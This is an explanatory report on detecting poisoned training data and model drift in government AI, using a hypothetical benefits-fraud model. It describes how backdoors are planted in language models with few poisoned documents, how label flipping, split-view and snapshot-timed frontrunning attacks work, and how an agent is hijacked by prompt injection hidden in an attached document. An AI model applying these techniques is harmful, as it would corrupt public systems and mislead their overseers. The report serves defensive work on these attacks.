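# Detecting manipulated training data and model drift in government AI systems

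## What are data poisoning and drift?

Unlike ordinary software, a machine-learning model takes its rules from past examples. A training program adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples, and an agency then applies the model to new cases. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data a model learns from, in order to change what the model does. Drift, which needs no attacker, occurs when the world changes and rules that fitted the old examples stop fitting new cases. Both lower model fidelity, which is how closely the outputs match the real-world facts they should describe or predict. Both can happen while the infrastructure controls around the model, such as access control and encryption, work as designed.

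### One model, from collection to retraining

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 200,000 claims a year and has enough investigators to check 10,000 of them. It wants to check the claims most likely to be fraudulent, so it builds a model that scores and ranks every claim.

The agency first collects three years of closed claims. Each record holds what the agency knew when the claim arrived (declared income, address history, bank details, distance to the nearest office) and the outcome of any investigation. The data can already be manipulated at this stage, because claimants supply much of it themselves, staff can edit case files, and some fields come from outside suppliers. The training program then finds the combinations of details that were associated with fraud in the past, and the agency tests the model on claims kept out of training.

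After deployment, the model scores new claims, and investigators work down the list. From then on, conditions can change so that the training data no longer reflects them. Once a year the agency adds the latest outcomes to the training file and retrains the model. Retraining brings the model up to date, but it also introduces any false data that someone has planted since the last round.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a real system with a feedback loop similar to the invented one. It covers Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can request before their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system, describes a classifier that assesses the risk of each request before payment. According to The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), the algorithm is trained on past claims, a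 person reviews high-scoring requests while payment is paused, and the outcome of the review is fed back into the algorithm.

Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and US, UK and New Zealand agencies divides the life of an AI system into six stages, from planning to operation. It lists maliciously modified data as a risk at every stage after planning, and drift only at the last two, when the system is in use.

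### Labels and baselines

A label is the true answer for a case, such as "fraudulent" or "honest" in the example, and is used to check the model's output. Government labels often arrive late because officials need time to establish the truth. An investigator has to obtain bank records and interview people, and the claimant may appeal. If a typical case takes six months to settle, the model will have scored another 100,000 claims before the agency learns how well it did on its first day. Other labels are late because the model predicts a future outcome. For example, a prediction about who will still be out of work in a year can't be checked until that year has passed.

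Many cases never get a label because investigators open only some of the files, often the ones the model flagged (the problem of selective labels). DWP has told a parliamentary committee that it has no formal random enquiry programme to measure what proportion of advance requests is fraudulent, and that it infers the level from wider fraud statistics. DWP's resulting estimate of fraud and error on advances in 2024-25 ranges from £0 to £60 million, or up to 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid in 1.4 million advances.

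Labels can also be wrong. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that DWP's algorithm learned from historical claimant data and fraud referrals. A referral means that somebody suspected fraud, which is weaker evidence than a finding of fraud.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that true labels are often unavailable while a system runs, so operators watch for changes in its inputs and predictions instead. To detect these changes, they need a baseline, which is a record of earlier data and performance to compare with later measurements. For the claims model, a useful baseline would include the distribution of every field in the training file, the share of claims above the threshold for a check, and the proportion of those checks that found fraud.

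### Poisoning by aim

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

Some attackers want to degrade a model's overall performance, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The simplest method is label flipping. Someone with editing rights changes "fraudulent" to "honest" on many closed files, and "honest" to "fraudulent" on many others, which makes the ranking worse for everybody. This may require poisoning a large percentage of the records, and it is comparatively easy to notice because the usual performance measures fall.

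A targeted attack changes a model's answers for a few chosen cases. Suppose a gang runs its claims through one sham employer. When earlier claims name that employer, an accomplice in the agency marks them as checked and honest, and the model learns to score such claims as low risk. Its accuracy on the remaining claims hardly changes, so the agency's annual test results would look much the same as the year before. NIST calls these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

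A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, pattern or circumstance. Here the attacker adds suspicious-looking claims to the training file, all labelled "honest" and all with the same odd phrase in the free-text box. Afterwards anybody who types the phrase gets a low score, including people who first applied after the attacker planted the records. In the earliest such attack in NIST's account, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen.

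A model with a backdoor behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. The triggers in early attacks on language models were short strings such as "cf", according to Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Later attackers used subtler triggers, such as a change in the syntax of a sentence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, distinguish backdoors, which preserve accuracy on clean inputs, from label flipping, which lowers overall performance.

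Outsiders who don't control the labels can also poison training data. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned records carry correct labels, and the attacker shapes only the rest of the record. A claimant is in roughly this position because he decides what goes on the form, and an investigator later assigns the label in good faith. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples but make more realistic assumptions about what an attacker can do.

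### Poisoning by point of entry

Poisoned data can enter during a model's original training. Agencies buy large language models trained on text that developers collect from across the web, where no one controls all the sources. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace its content. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners estimate that an attacker could buy enough control to poison a dataset effectively for roughly $1,000 in many cases, and for $60 in some.

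Attackers can also poison the data used in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, or the user feedback collected when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. NIST cites work in which a language model trained on poisoned feedback responded to a trigger word by giving answers it would otherwise refuse. A supplier can also tamper with the training procedure itself and deliver a model that contains a backdoor. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning and use "data poisoning" only for changes to the training data.

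Attackers can also poison a model that is retrained on data from daily operation. The real incidents that NIST describes all involved updates after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to teach Gmail's spam filter to let their later messages through. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify that family of ransomware. None of these was a government model. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but members of the public have some of that control when a system keeps learning from their input.

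Retraining is the normal remedy for drift, but it also gives attackers a chance to poison the model. NIST describes detectors that monitor industrial plants for attacks. Operators often retrain these detectors because a plant's normal signals change slowly over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the detector will then miss the real attack.

Two other kinds of attack don't count as data poisoning because they leave the training data unchanged. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads while in use, such as a document attached to a claim. Evasion uses an input designed to fool a sound model. For example, people wore masks or used deepfakes to get past the face recognition that US state agencies used for unemployment benefits.

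### Three kinds of drift

Write x for everything in a claim's record and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of record and label, and it has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) is how common each kind of claim is. P(y | x) is the chance that a claim of that kind is fraudulent, and this is the quantity that the training program tries to estimate. The same joint distribution also equals P(y) P(x | y), where P(y) is the overall rate of fraud and P(x | y) describes what fraudulent and honest claims look like. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines the three changes from these terms, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives much the same definitions:

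- Data drift is a change in P(x), the inputs. In its strict form, covariate shift, P(y | x) stays the same.
- Label shift is a change in P(y), while P(x | y) stays the same.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. In the strict form P(x) stays the same.

Invented figures show how differently these behave. Suppose that the claims model uses a single fact, whether the claimant has recently moved house.

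| | Claims from recent movers | Fraud among movers | Fraud among the rest | Fraud overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 4% |
| After data drift | 40% | 10% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| After label shift | 21% | 19% | 5.1% | 8% |
| After concept drift | 20% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 4% |

Under data drift, more claims come from movers, perhaps because a housing scheme has relocated many tenants. Each score is still right, but twice as many claims look suspicious, and investigators can't keep up. Under label shift, the fraud rate has doubled, so every score is about half of what it should be, although the ranking is still correct. The share of movers among incoming claims has barely changed, from 20% to 21%. Concept drift is the worst of the three here. Fraudsters have learned to keep a stable address, so the ranking is reversed and investigators spend their time on movers, who are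 now the safer group. Neither the share of movers nor the overall fraud rate has changed.

US veterans' hospitals provide a government example of data drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a paper on clinical models, describes how Davis and colleagues built models of kidney injury from 2003 admissions to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and followed the models to 2012. Over those years, the patient population became older, and more patients had a history of cancer or diabetes.

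The nearest example of label shift is Universal Credit itself. Its overpayment rate fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in the year to 2024-25, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. The example is only a loose fit because the rate appears to measure money rather than claims, and it does not show whether the overpaid claims still looked the same as before.

Heart surgery in Great Britain and Ireland, most of it in public hospitals, gives a clearer example of concept drift. EuroSCORE is a formula that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after cardiac surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while the observed death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If the formula stayed the same, predicted risk must have risen because the risk factors in patients'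 records had worsened. The most likely explanation for the fall in deaths is that patients with a given record faced a lower risk than before, presumably because care had improved.

EuroSCORE thus shows data drift and concept drift together, and the two probably usually occur together. In the veterans' hospitals, too, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% while the patients became sicker. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that arises when one follows the other.

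The terminology is also unsettled. Tasche gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions, which differs from label shift because predictions can change while the true outcomes do not. An agency that sees "drift monitoring" in a vendor's contract should therefore ask which quantity the vendor measures.

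### Faults in the data pipeline

The data pipeline is the chain of programs that carries data from its source to the model. Suppose an upstream office switches the distance field in the claims file from miles to kilometres. A claimant who lives 10 miles from the nearest office now appears in the file with the number 16, which the model treats as 16 miles. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list this change of units among the causes of data drift, since the numbers reaching the model do change. Naveed and colleagues treat such faults, along with missing values and corrupted data, as separate from drift. Their distinction is more useful for an agency because the remedy is different. The claimants haven't moved, so the agency has to convert the field back and rescore the claims processed in the meantime. Retraining would do harm, because the training file would then mix distances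 in miles and kilometres with nothing to tell them apart.

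## Why do infrastructure controls miss poisoned data and failing models?

Infrastructure controls compare a system with records about the system itself, such as a stored file hash, a list of permitted users or an expected response time. They would have raised no alarm when the upstream office switched from miles to kilometres, because the office had permission to send the file, the file arrived intact, and the model scored every claim in it without an error message. Poisoned data and drift are mismatches between the model and the outside world. To find them, somebody has to check the data against the facts they describe, or the model's answers against what happened.

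### What each control proves

Suppose the gang's accomplice in the benefits agency opens fifty old claims that name the sham employer and marks each one as checked and legitimate. That night the agency exports its closed claims to a training file.

The agency protects the file with a hash, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, so anyone who recomputes the hash later and gets the same result can be confident that the file is the same. To identify itself as the signer, the agency adds a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key, and others check the signature with a matching public key. The hash and the signature show that the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it, but they cannot reveal changes made before then. The fifty false labels were in the database before the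 export, so the agency signed them along with the true ones, and the file passes both checks.

Access control checks whether an account has permission to write a record, but not whether the record is true. An insider working with an attacker has that permission, and so does a claimant who enters a false address on the official form. Encryption stops people without the key from reading the data, but a false record is still false after decryption.

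Uptime monitoring sends a request every minute or so and records whether a reply came and how long it took. It misses the manipulation because the model returns low scores for the gang's claims as quickly as it returns correct scores for everyone else's. Security patches and network monitoring don't help either, since the accomplice exploited no software flaw and sent no unusual traffic.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge this limit when they recommend content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits. They note that credentials alone do not let anyone determine whether the content is "true". They therefore treat checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material as a separate task from signing it, and ask organisations to check "as much as possible" before they take the data in. They also advise buyers to consider requiring suppliers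 to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data, though such a certificate would not cover poisoning that the supplier hasn't discovered.

### Monitoring the service and monitoring the answers

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, distinguishes two activities that agencies can easily confuse. Operational monitoring measures the infrastructure to keep service consistent, while functionality monitoring measures whether the system still works as intended. An operational dashboard can look normal even if the claims model's ranking has reversed.

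Operational monitoring is also much easier to do, because the machines produce the measurements automatically. Rao and colleagues report that the main difficulty there is logs scattered across many connected systems. For monitoring functionality, they list a shortage of reliable correct answers to check outputs against, the difficulty of detecting drift, the work of tracking performance over long periods, and the lack of established baselines and thresholds. One workshop participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?"

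These are practitioners' opinions, gathered mainly with generative AI in mind, and they don't measure how often monitoring fails. But the same difficulties apply to the claims model. The agency can learn within a minute that its scoring service has stopped, but it has to wait for labels that arrive late to learn that the scores have become wrong. Until then, the operational figures can give false reassurance. Another participant warned that organisations without enough AI experts risk "blind spots and overconfidence".

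### Two attacks on data from the web

The low prices the Australian Cyber Security Centre cites for poisoning web data come from research that tested how an attacker could get false material into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks, only one of which a hash can stop.

A hash can stop split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys expired domains on a dataset's list of web addresses. Image datasets often list only the addresses of pictures, because storing the pictures would be too expensive or would raise privacy or copyright problems. Everyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after the dataset's creators collected them. If an attacker has replaced a picture in the meantime, later users get different content from what the creators saw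 at the same address.

Carlini and colleagues found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. That is roughly 40,000 images, but an attack can work with far fewer. In a simulation, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. Attacks intended to make an image-safety filter flag a chosen image succeeded in more than 90% of cases.

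To measure the attack's reach, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they poisoned none. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone else had already used the method and found none.

The defence is to publish a hash with each address. The compiler computes h = H(x) from the original picture x. A user who later receives a picture x′ computes H(x′) and discards the picture if the result differs from h. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to publish such hashes, but their research also shows several ways in which a hash can fail in practice:

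- The compiler can compute it too late. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total. A hash computed that day could have certified an attacker's replacement.
- It can cover the wrong thing. One version of the LAION-5B dataset had hashes of the addresses and captions, which left the pictures unprotected.
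- Users can ignore it. Two older datasets of faces came with hashes, but nearly all the download programs that other people had written for them skipped the check.

The check also rejects many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues had 3.3 million pictures from a 2018 download. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures, and a hash cannot distinguish these changes from an attack. Applying the check strictly would have discarded about 60% of the pictures still online.

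The other attack, frontrunning, puts false content into the data before anyone computes a hash. Wikipedia's editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But AI developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, called snapshots, and the copying followed a predictable schedule when Carlini and colleagues studied it. For the English edition, it began on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could therefore use the timing of the previous snapshot to predict when an article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker would change the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the change permanently, even if an editor undid it on Wikipedia an hour later.

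Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in this way. They made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on suspicious addresses would keep a real attacker from reaching that share. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of what the timing alone would allow. Most of the other language editions they examined were more exposed, partly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

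A hash of the finished snapshot cannot reveal these edits, and a signature would authenticate them along with the rest of the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues instead propose two ways to give editors more time to read the content. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to find a bad edit, the chance that the article is copied in that time is 2.5/24, or about 10%. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, which would raise the share of bad edits removed from 50% to 90%. Both remedies fail if the editors don't recognise the content as false.

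An agency that exports its training data on a known date has the same weakness. If the benefits agency always exports on 1 April, the accomplice can mark the gang's claims as honest on 31 March and change them back on 2 April. The signed training file will still contain the false labels after the live database has been corrected.

### Which failures do the controls reveal?

| Failure | Hash and signature checks | Access controls and edit logs | Network and uptime monitoring |
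|---|---|---|---|
| File altered after signing | Yes, at the next check | Sometimes: the log may identify the editor | May show a break-in, but not which records changed |
| False record from an authorised source | No: the record was false before signing | No alarm, but the log names the author | No |
| Edit made just before a snapshot | No: the signed copy contains the edit | No alarm, but the log shows the edit and its reversal | No |
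| Upstream change of units | No: the file arrives as the sender made it | No: the sender has permission | No, unless the change causes an error |
| Vendor's model update | Only if the agency holds the model file | No: the vendor has permission | Only by chance, for example if replies slow down |
| Concept drift | No: no file has changed | No: nobody has edited anything | No |

Only a change to a signed file reliably sets off an alarm. The edit logs contain evidence of a false record or an edit made before the snapshot, but somebody needs a reason to look for it. When a vendor updates a model hosted on its own servers, the agency may have no evidence of the change, because it never receives a file to hash. Concept drift leaves no trace in any of these controls, because the training file, the model and the server all stay the same when, for example, fraudsters learn to keep a stable address.

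### Miscalculated risk scores in Allegheny County

A fault at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania shows how a government model can give wrong answers while appearing to run normally. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. It used county records about the family and displayed a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicted a child's removal from home reached 18, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

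*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that when a call came in, some of the database queries that supplied the model wrongly returned zeros, including for the family's past contact with child-welfare services. Zero is a valid entry in such a field because a family with no history would have the same value. The model still produced a score, and neither an uptime monitor nor an access log would have shown anything unusual.

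De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those that workers had seen up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct. When a score was too low, the workers often investigated anyway. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, against about 30% of the rest. They were less successful with scores that were too high, and clearly departed from them only at the top of the range. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those marked by mistake.

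The investigation results suggest that the workers had good reasons. In the same 11-to-15 range, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others. Only reports that a worker chose to investigate have these outcomes, so they don't show how many at-risk children the workers missed.

The workers had information that the model lacked, because they heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records. They also had experience making these decisions without a score. The tool did not show them the inputs behind the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault itself if it had, but they also say workers might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records. Because the study looked back at past decisions, it could not test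 which conditions made the difference.

The benefits agency would have less protection from a similar fault. In Allegheny County, a worker considered each report regardless of its score. The agency's investigators open only the claims at the top of the list, so if missing data pushed a fraudulent claim to the bottom, nobody would read the file and notice the mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that such technical faults are not uncommon, but organisations rarely disclose them as the county did.

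### What the controls contribute

Infrastructure controls still block some poisoning routes. If only a few people can edit closed claims, an outsider can't flip thousands of labels and is limited to what he can write on a form. Carlini and colleagues describe hash checks as "perfect protection" against split-view poisoning, though the checks also discard some pictures. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend checking a training database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abandoning the run and auditing the whole database.

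The controls also provide evidence for later investigations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to record the provenance of their data in a signed, append-only log, which keeps the old entry whenever someone adds a new one. Such a log would contain the accomplice's changes on 31 March and 2 April. Once the agency suspected the gang's claims, it could see who had edited them and what else that person had changed, restore the earlier labels and retrain the model. Without the log, it might have to discard the whole year's data.

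Detection methods also depend on infrastructure controls. Every test for drift compares new data with a baseline, so an attacker who could rewrite the baseline could hide a change. A hash of the baseline would reveal the rewrite. A hash of the model file helps narrow down the cause when the model's results get worse. If the hash still matches, the agency can rule out a replaced or altered file and look instead at the incoming data and changes in the outside world.

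The agency cannot tell from any of this evidence which records to suspect. To find out, it has to examine the content itself, using separate screening methods.

### What conventional monitoring fails to capture

On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incident management with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST's report on the workshop found that three standard kinds of monitoring may miss important events in AI systems: network monitoring (traffic between computers), endpoint monitoring (the programs on each computer) and identity monitoring (accounts and their permissions). These events include prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software.

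Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent to process simple claims, and a claimant attaches a document with a hidden instruction to approve the payment. The agent reads the document and approves the claim. The network traffic is ordinary, the computer runs an approved program, and the agent's account has permission to approve claims. The evidence of the attack is in the document and in the steps the model took to reach its decision. Kyriakos Lambros of the security vendor Zenity wrote in the abstract for his workshop talk that detection signals "move into the model's reasoning layer" (NIST, 2026). Vendors have a commercial interest in this claim, but the workshop participants also made records of that layer a technical priority.

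The discussion was mostly about agents, and the published accounts give no figures for how often conventional monitoring fails. The finding about changes in a model's behaviour applies more widely, since both poisoning and vendor updates can cause such changes. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports the more general conclusion that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs.

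Better logs would help investigators, who can't always reproduce an incident by running an AI system again because it may give different outputs under similar conditions. They need records of the original prompts and outputs, but in a benefits agency those records would contain claimants' personal details. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between keeping such records for investigations and protecting the sensitive information in them.

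NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The accomplice's false labels would fall under the first part, but the Allegheny fault, which had no attacker, would fall only under the second, which NIST has not yet committed to. NIST may also extend its guidance on logs to cover provenance and model events such as retraining, but it has set no deadlines for any of this work.

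## Can manipulated records be found before training?

Screening can catch crude manipulation, such as gibberish, mass copies of one record, or a wrong label among correct ones. It is much less reliable when poisoned records look like the rest of the file, and in several 2026 tests it found almost none of them. Poisoned records are also hard to find because an attacker may need very few.

### How many poisoned documents does an attack need?

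Earlier research on language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

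Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so gibberish has high perplexity. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

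The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests except those followed by a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

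This result weakens one piece of official advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. That may work against false statements, because clean documents contradict them. But a backdoor's trigger phrase probably appears in no clean document, so adding more clean text would not counteract it. Clean text may be more effective if the model trains on it after the poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and it slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

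The researchers tested only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They do not claim that an attacker could corrupt a commercial chatbot with 250 documents. Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the study, adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety rules. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since reported backdoors that survived clean post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but with 0.1% of the data poisoned, about 600 times the share in the earlier study's 13-billion-parameter model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning varied with a model's size and how far its training had progressed. A few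 hundred poisoned documents can therefore be enough to plant a backdoor, but fewer than 250 cannot be assumed to be safe.

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set, rather than producing enough of it. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. This order helps the defender only if the inspection can find the text.

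### Why rare poison is hard to find

Suppose that a developer has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. These invented rates are generous, but they give:

- Poisoned documents flagged: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248
- Clean documents flagged: 0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000
- Precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned: 248 / (248 + 100,000) ≈ 0.25%

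A reviewer would have to read about 400 flagged documents to find one poisoned document. The filter could wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in 400,000 for half of its flags to be correct.

The developer doesn't have to read the flagged documents, however. It could delete them all, losing 0.1% of its clean text and leaving two or three poisoned documents in place, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Low precision is therefore tolerable for web text, and the detection rate matters more. A filter that caught half of the poisoned documents would leave 125, which nobody has shown to be harmless.

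Deletion is riskier for an agency because its records describe people. If a filter removes honest but unusual claims, the model has fewer examples of such claimants and may score them badly. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for training data that combines several media, warns that filtering can remove legitimate records from some sources more often than from others. It also warns against treating a removal as proof of malicious intent. An agency needs the same caution when it traces a flagged record to a claimant or one of its staff.

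An agency, however, has far fewer records to search. The benefits agency's investigators label about 30,000 claims in three years, and the accomplice falsified 50 of those labels. A filter with the same error rates would catch nearly all 50 and wrongly flag about 30 others, for a precision of roughly 62%. Investigators could review those 80 files by hand. But real screening methods don't have such low error rates, and each works only against certain kinds of manipulation.

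### Agreement between independent sources

For data collected from the web, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend relying on consensus. A developer could, for example, trust an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to plant a false caption on many sites.

Keeping only information that appears on more than one site assumes that the sites are independent, but websites often copy one another, so a hundred pages may repeat a single false source. The rule also discards true information that appears in only one place, which is common for local or specialised subjects. The guidance calls filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it.

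The benefits agency can check a claim against records that the claimant doesn't control, comparing declared income with tax records and the employer's name with the company register. A sham employer with no premises and no other staff might stand out. The comparison proves little, however, when both records come from the same source, such as an employer that also reports the wages to the tax authority.

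Labels are harder to compare with another source because the investigator's entry is usually the only record of the result. One check is whether the case file contains what an investigation normally produces, such as interview notes and bank statements. The accomplice only changed a field in the database, so the fifty files might have none of these. A more thorough check is to have a second investigator reopen a sample of the files marked honest and reach a decision without seeing the first result. This takes staff time, but it tests whether the label is correct.

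### Duplicate and near-duplicate records

An attacker who wants many poisoned records may simply copy one. To find exact copies, a program computes a hash of every record and looks for hashes that occur more than once. Near-duplicates have different hashes, so the program has to measure how much text two records share. It can cut each record into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and compare the two sets of runs, A and B:

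similarity = (number of runs in both A and B) / (number of runs in A or B)

Identical texts score 1 and texts with no run in common score 0. A collection of 100 million documents contains about 5 quadrillion pairs, so developers first use approximate methods to group documents that are likely to be similar. Removing near-duplicates is already the last step in a typical process for preparing web text, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

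The method assumes that poisoned records share most of their text. The documents in the 250-document study shared little except the trigger phrase, so a comparison of whole documents would probably have missed them. Listing rare phrases that recur and always come with the same label would be a more useful test for the claims file. Most matches would probably be innocent, though. An advice charity may write the same paragraph for hundreds of clients, and relatives at one address may submit nearly identical forms.

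Duplicate removal can also interfere with checking whether sources agree, because it deletes the repeated records that the check counts as support. A developer who uses both should therefore count the separate sources before deleting the copies.

### Labels that disagree with similar records

If someone flips labels at random, a mislabeled record will often resemble records with correct labels. A program can look for these cases by finding the records most similar to each record, perhaps the nearest ten, and counting how many have the same label. For example, it would flag a claim labeled honest for review if nine of the ten most similar claims were labeled fraudulent.

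This works best when the two classes are easy to tell apart and both are common, but fraud is rare. In the invented figures for the claims model, only 10% of claims from recent movers were fraudulent. A typical fraudulent claim from a mover therefore has about nine honest claims among its ten nearest neighbours. Changing its label to "honest" makes it agree with its neighbours, while correctly labelled fraud looks suspicious. An agency that deleted every flagged record would lose many of its true fraud cases. The problem is smaller among investigated claims, where fraud is more common, but it doesn't disappear.

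The comparison can also fail when the false labels are clustered. The accomplice's fifty claims all name one employer and may be alike in other ways, so each claim's nearest neighbours may be others from the gang with the same false label.

It can't find clean-label poisoning at all, because there is no wrong label to find.

### Spectral signatures

Another way to look for poisoned records is to examine how a trained model represents them. Before a neural network gives an answer, it converts each input into a list of numbers called a representation. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) argues that a network would learn to amplify a trigger, because the trigger by itself predicts the label. The representations of poisoned records should then differ from those of clean records with the same label.

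The developer first trains a trial model on the suspect data. Then, for each label:

1. Compute the representation R(xᵢ) of every record xᵢ with that label, and their average, R̄.
2. Subtract R̄ from each representation and find the direction v in which the results vary most.
3. Give each record the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the records with the highest scores.

A record's score is its squared distance from the average, measured along v. The developer sets an upper limit, ε, on the number of poisoned records, and the algorithm removes 1.5 × ε outliers from each label. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the remaining records.

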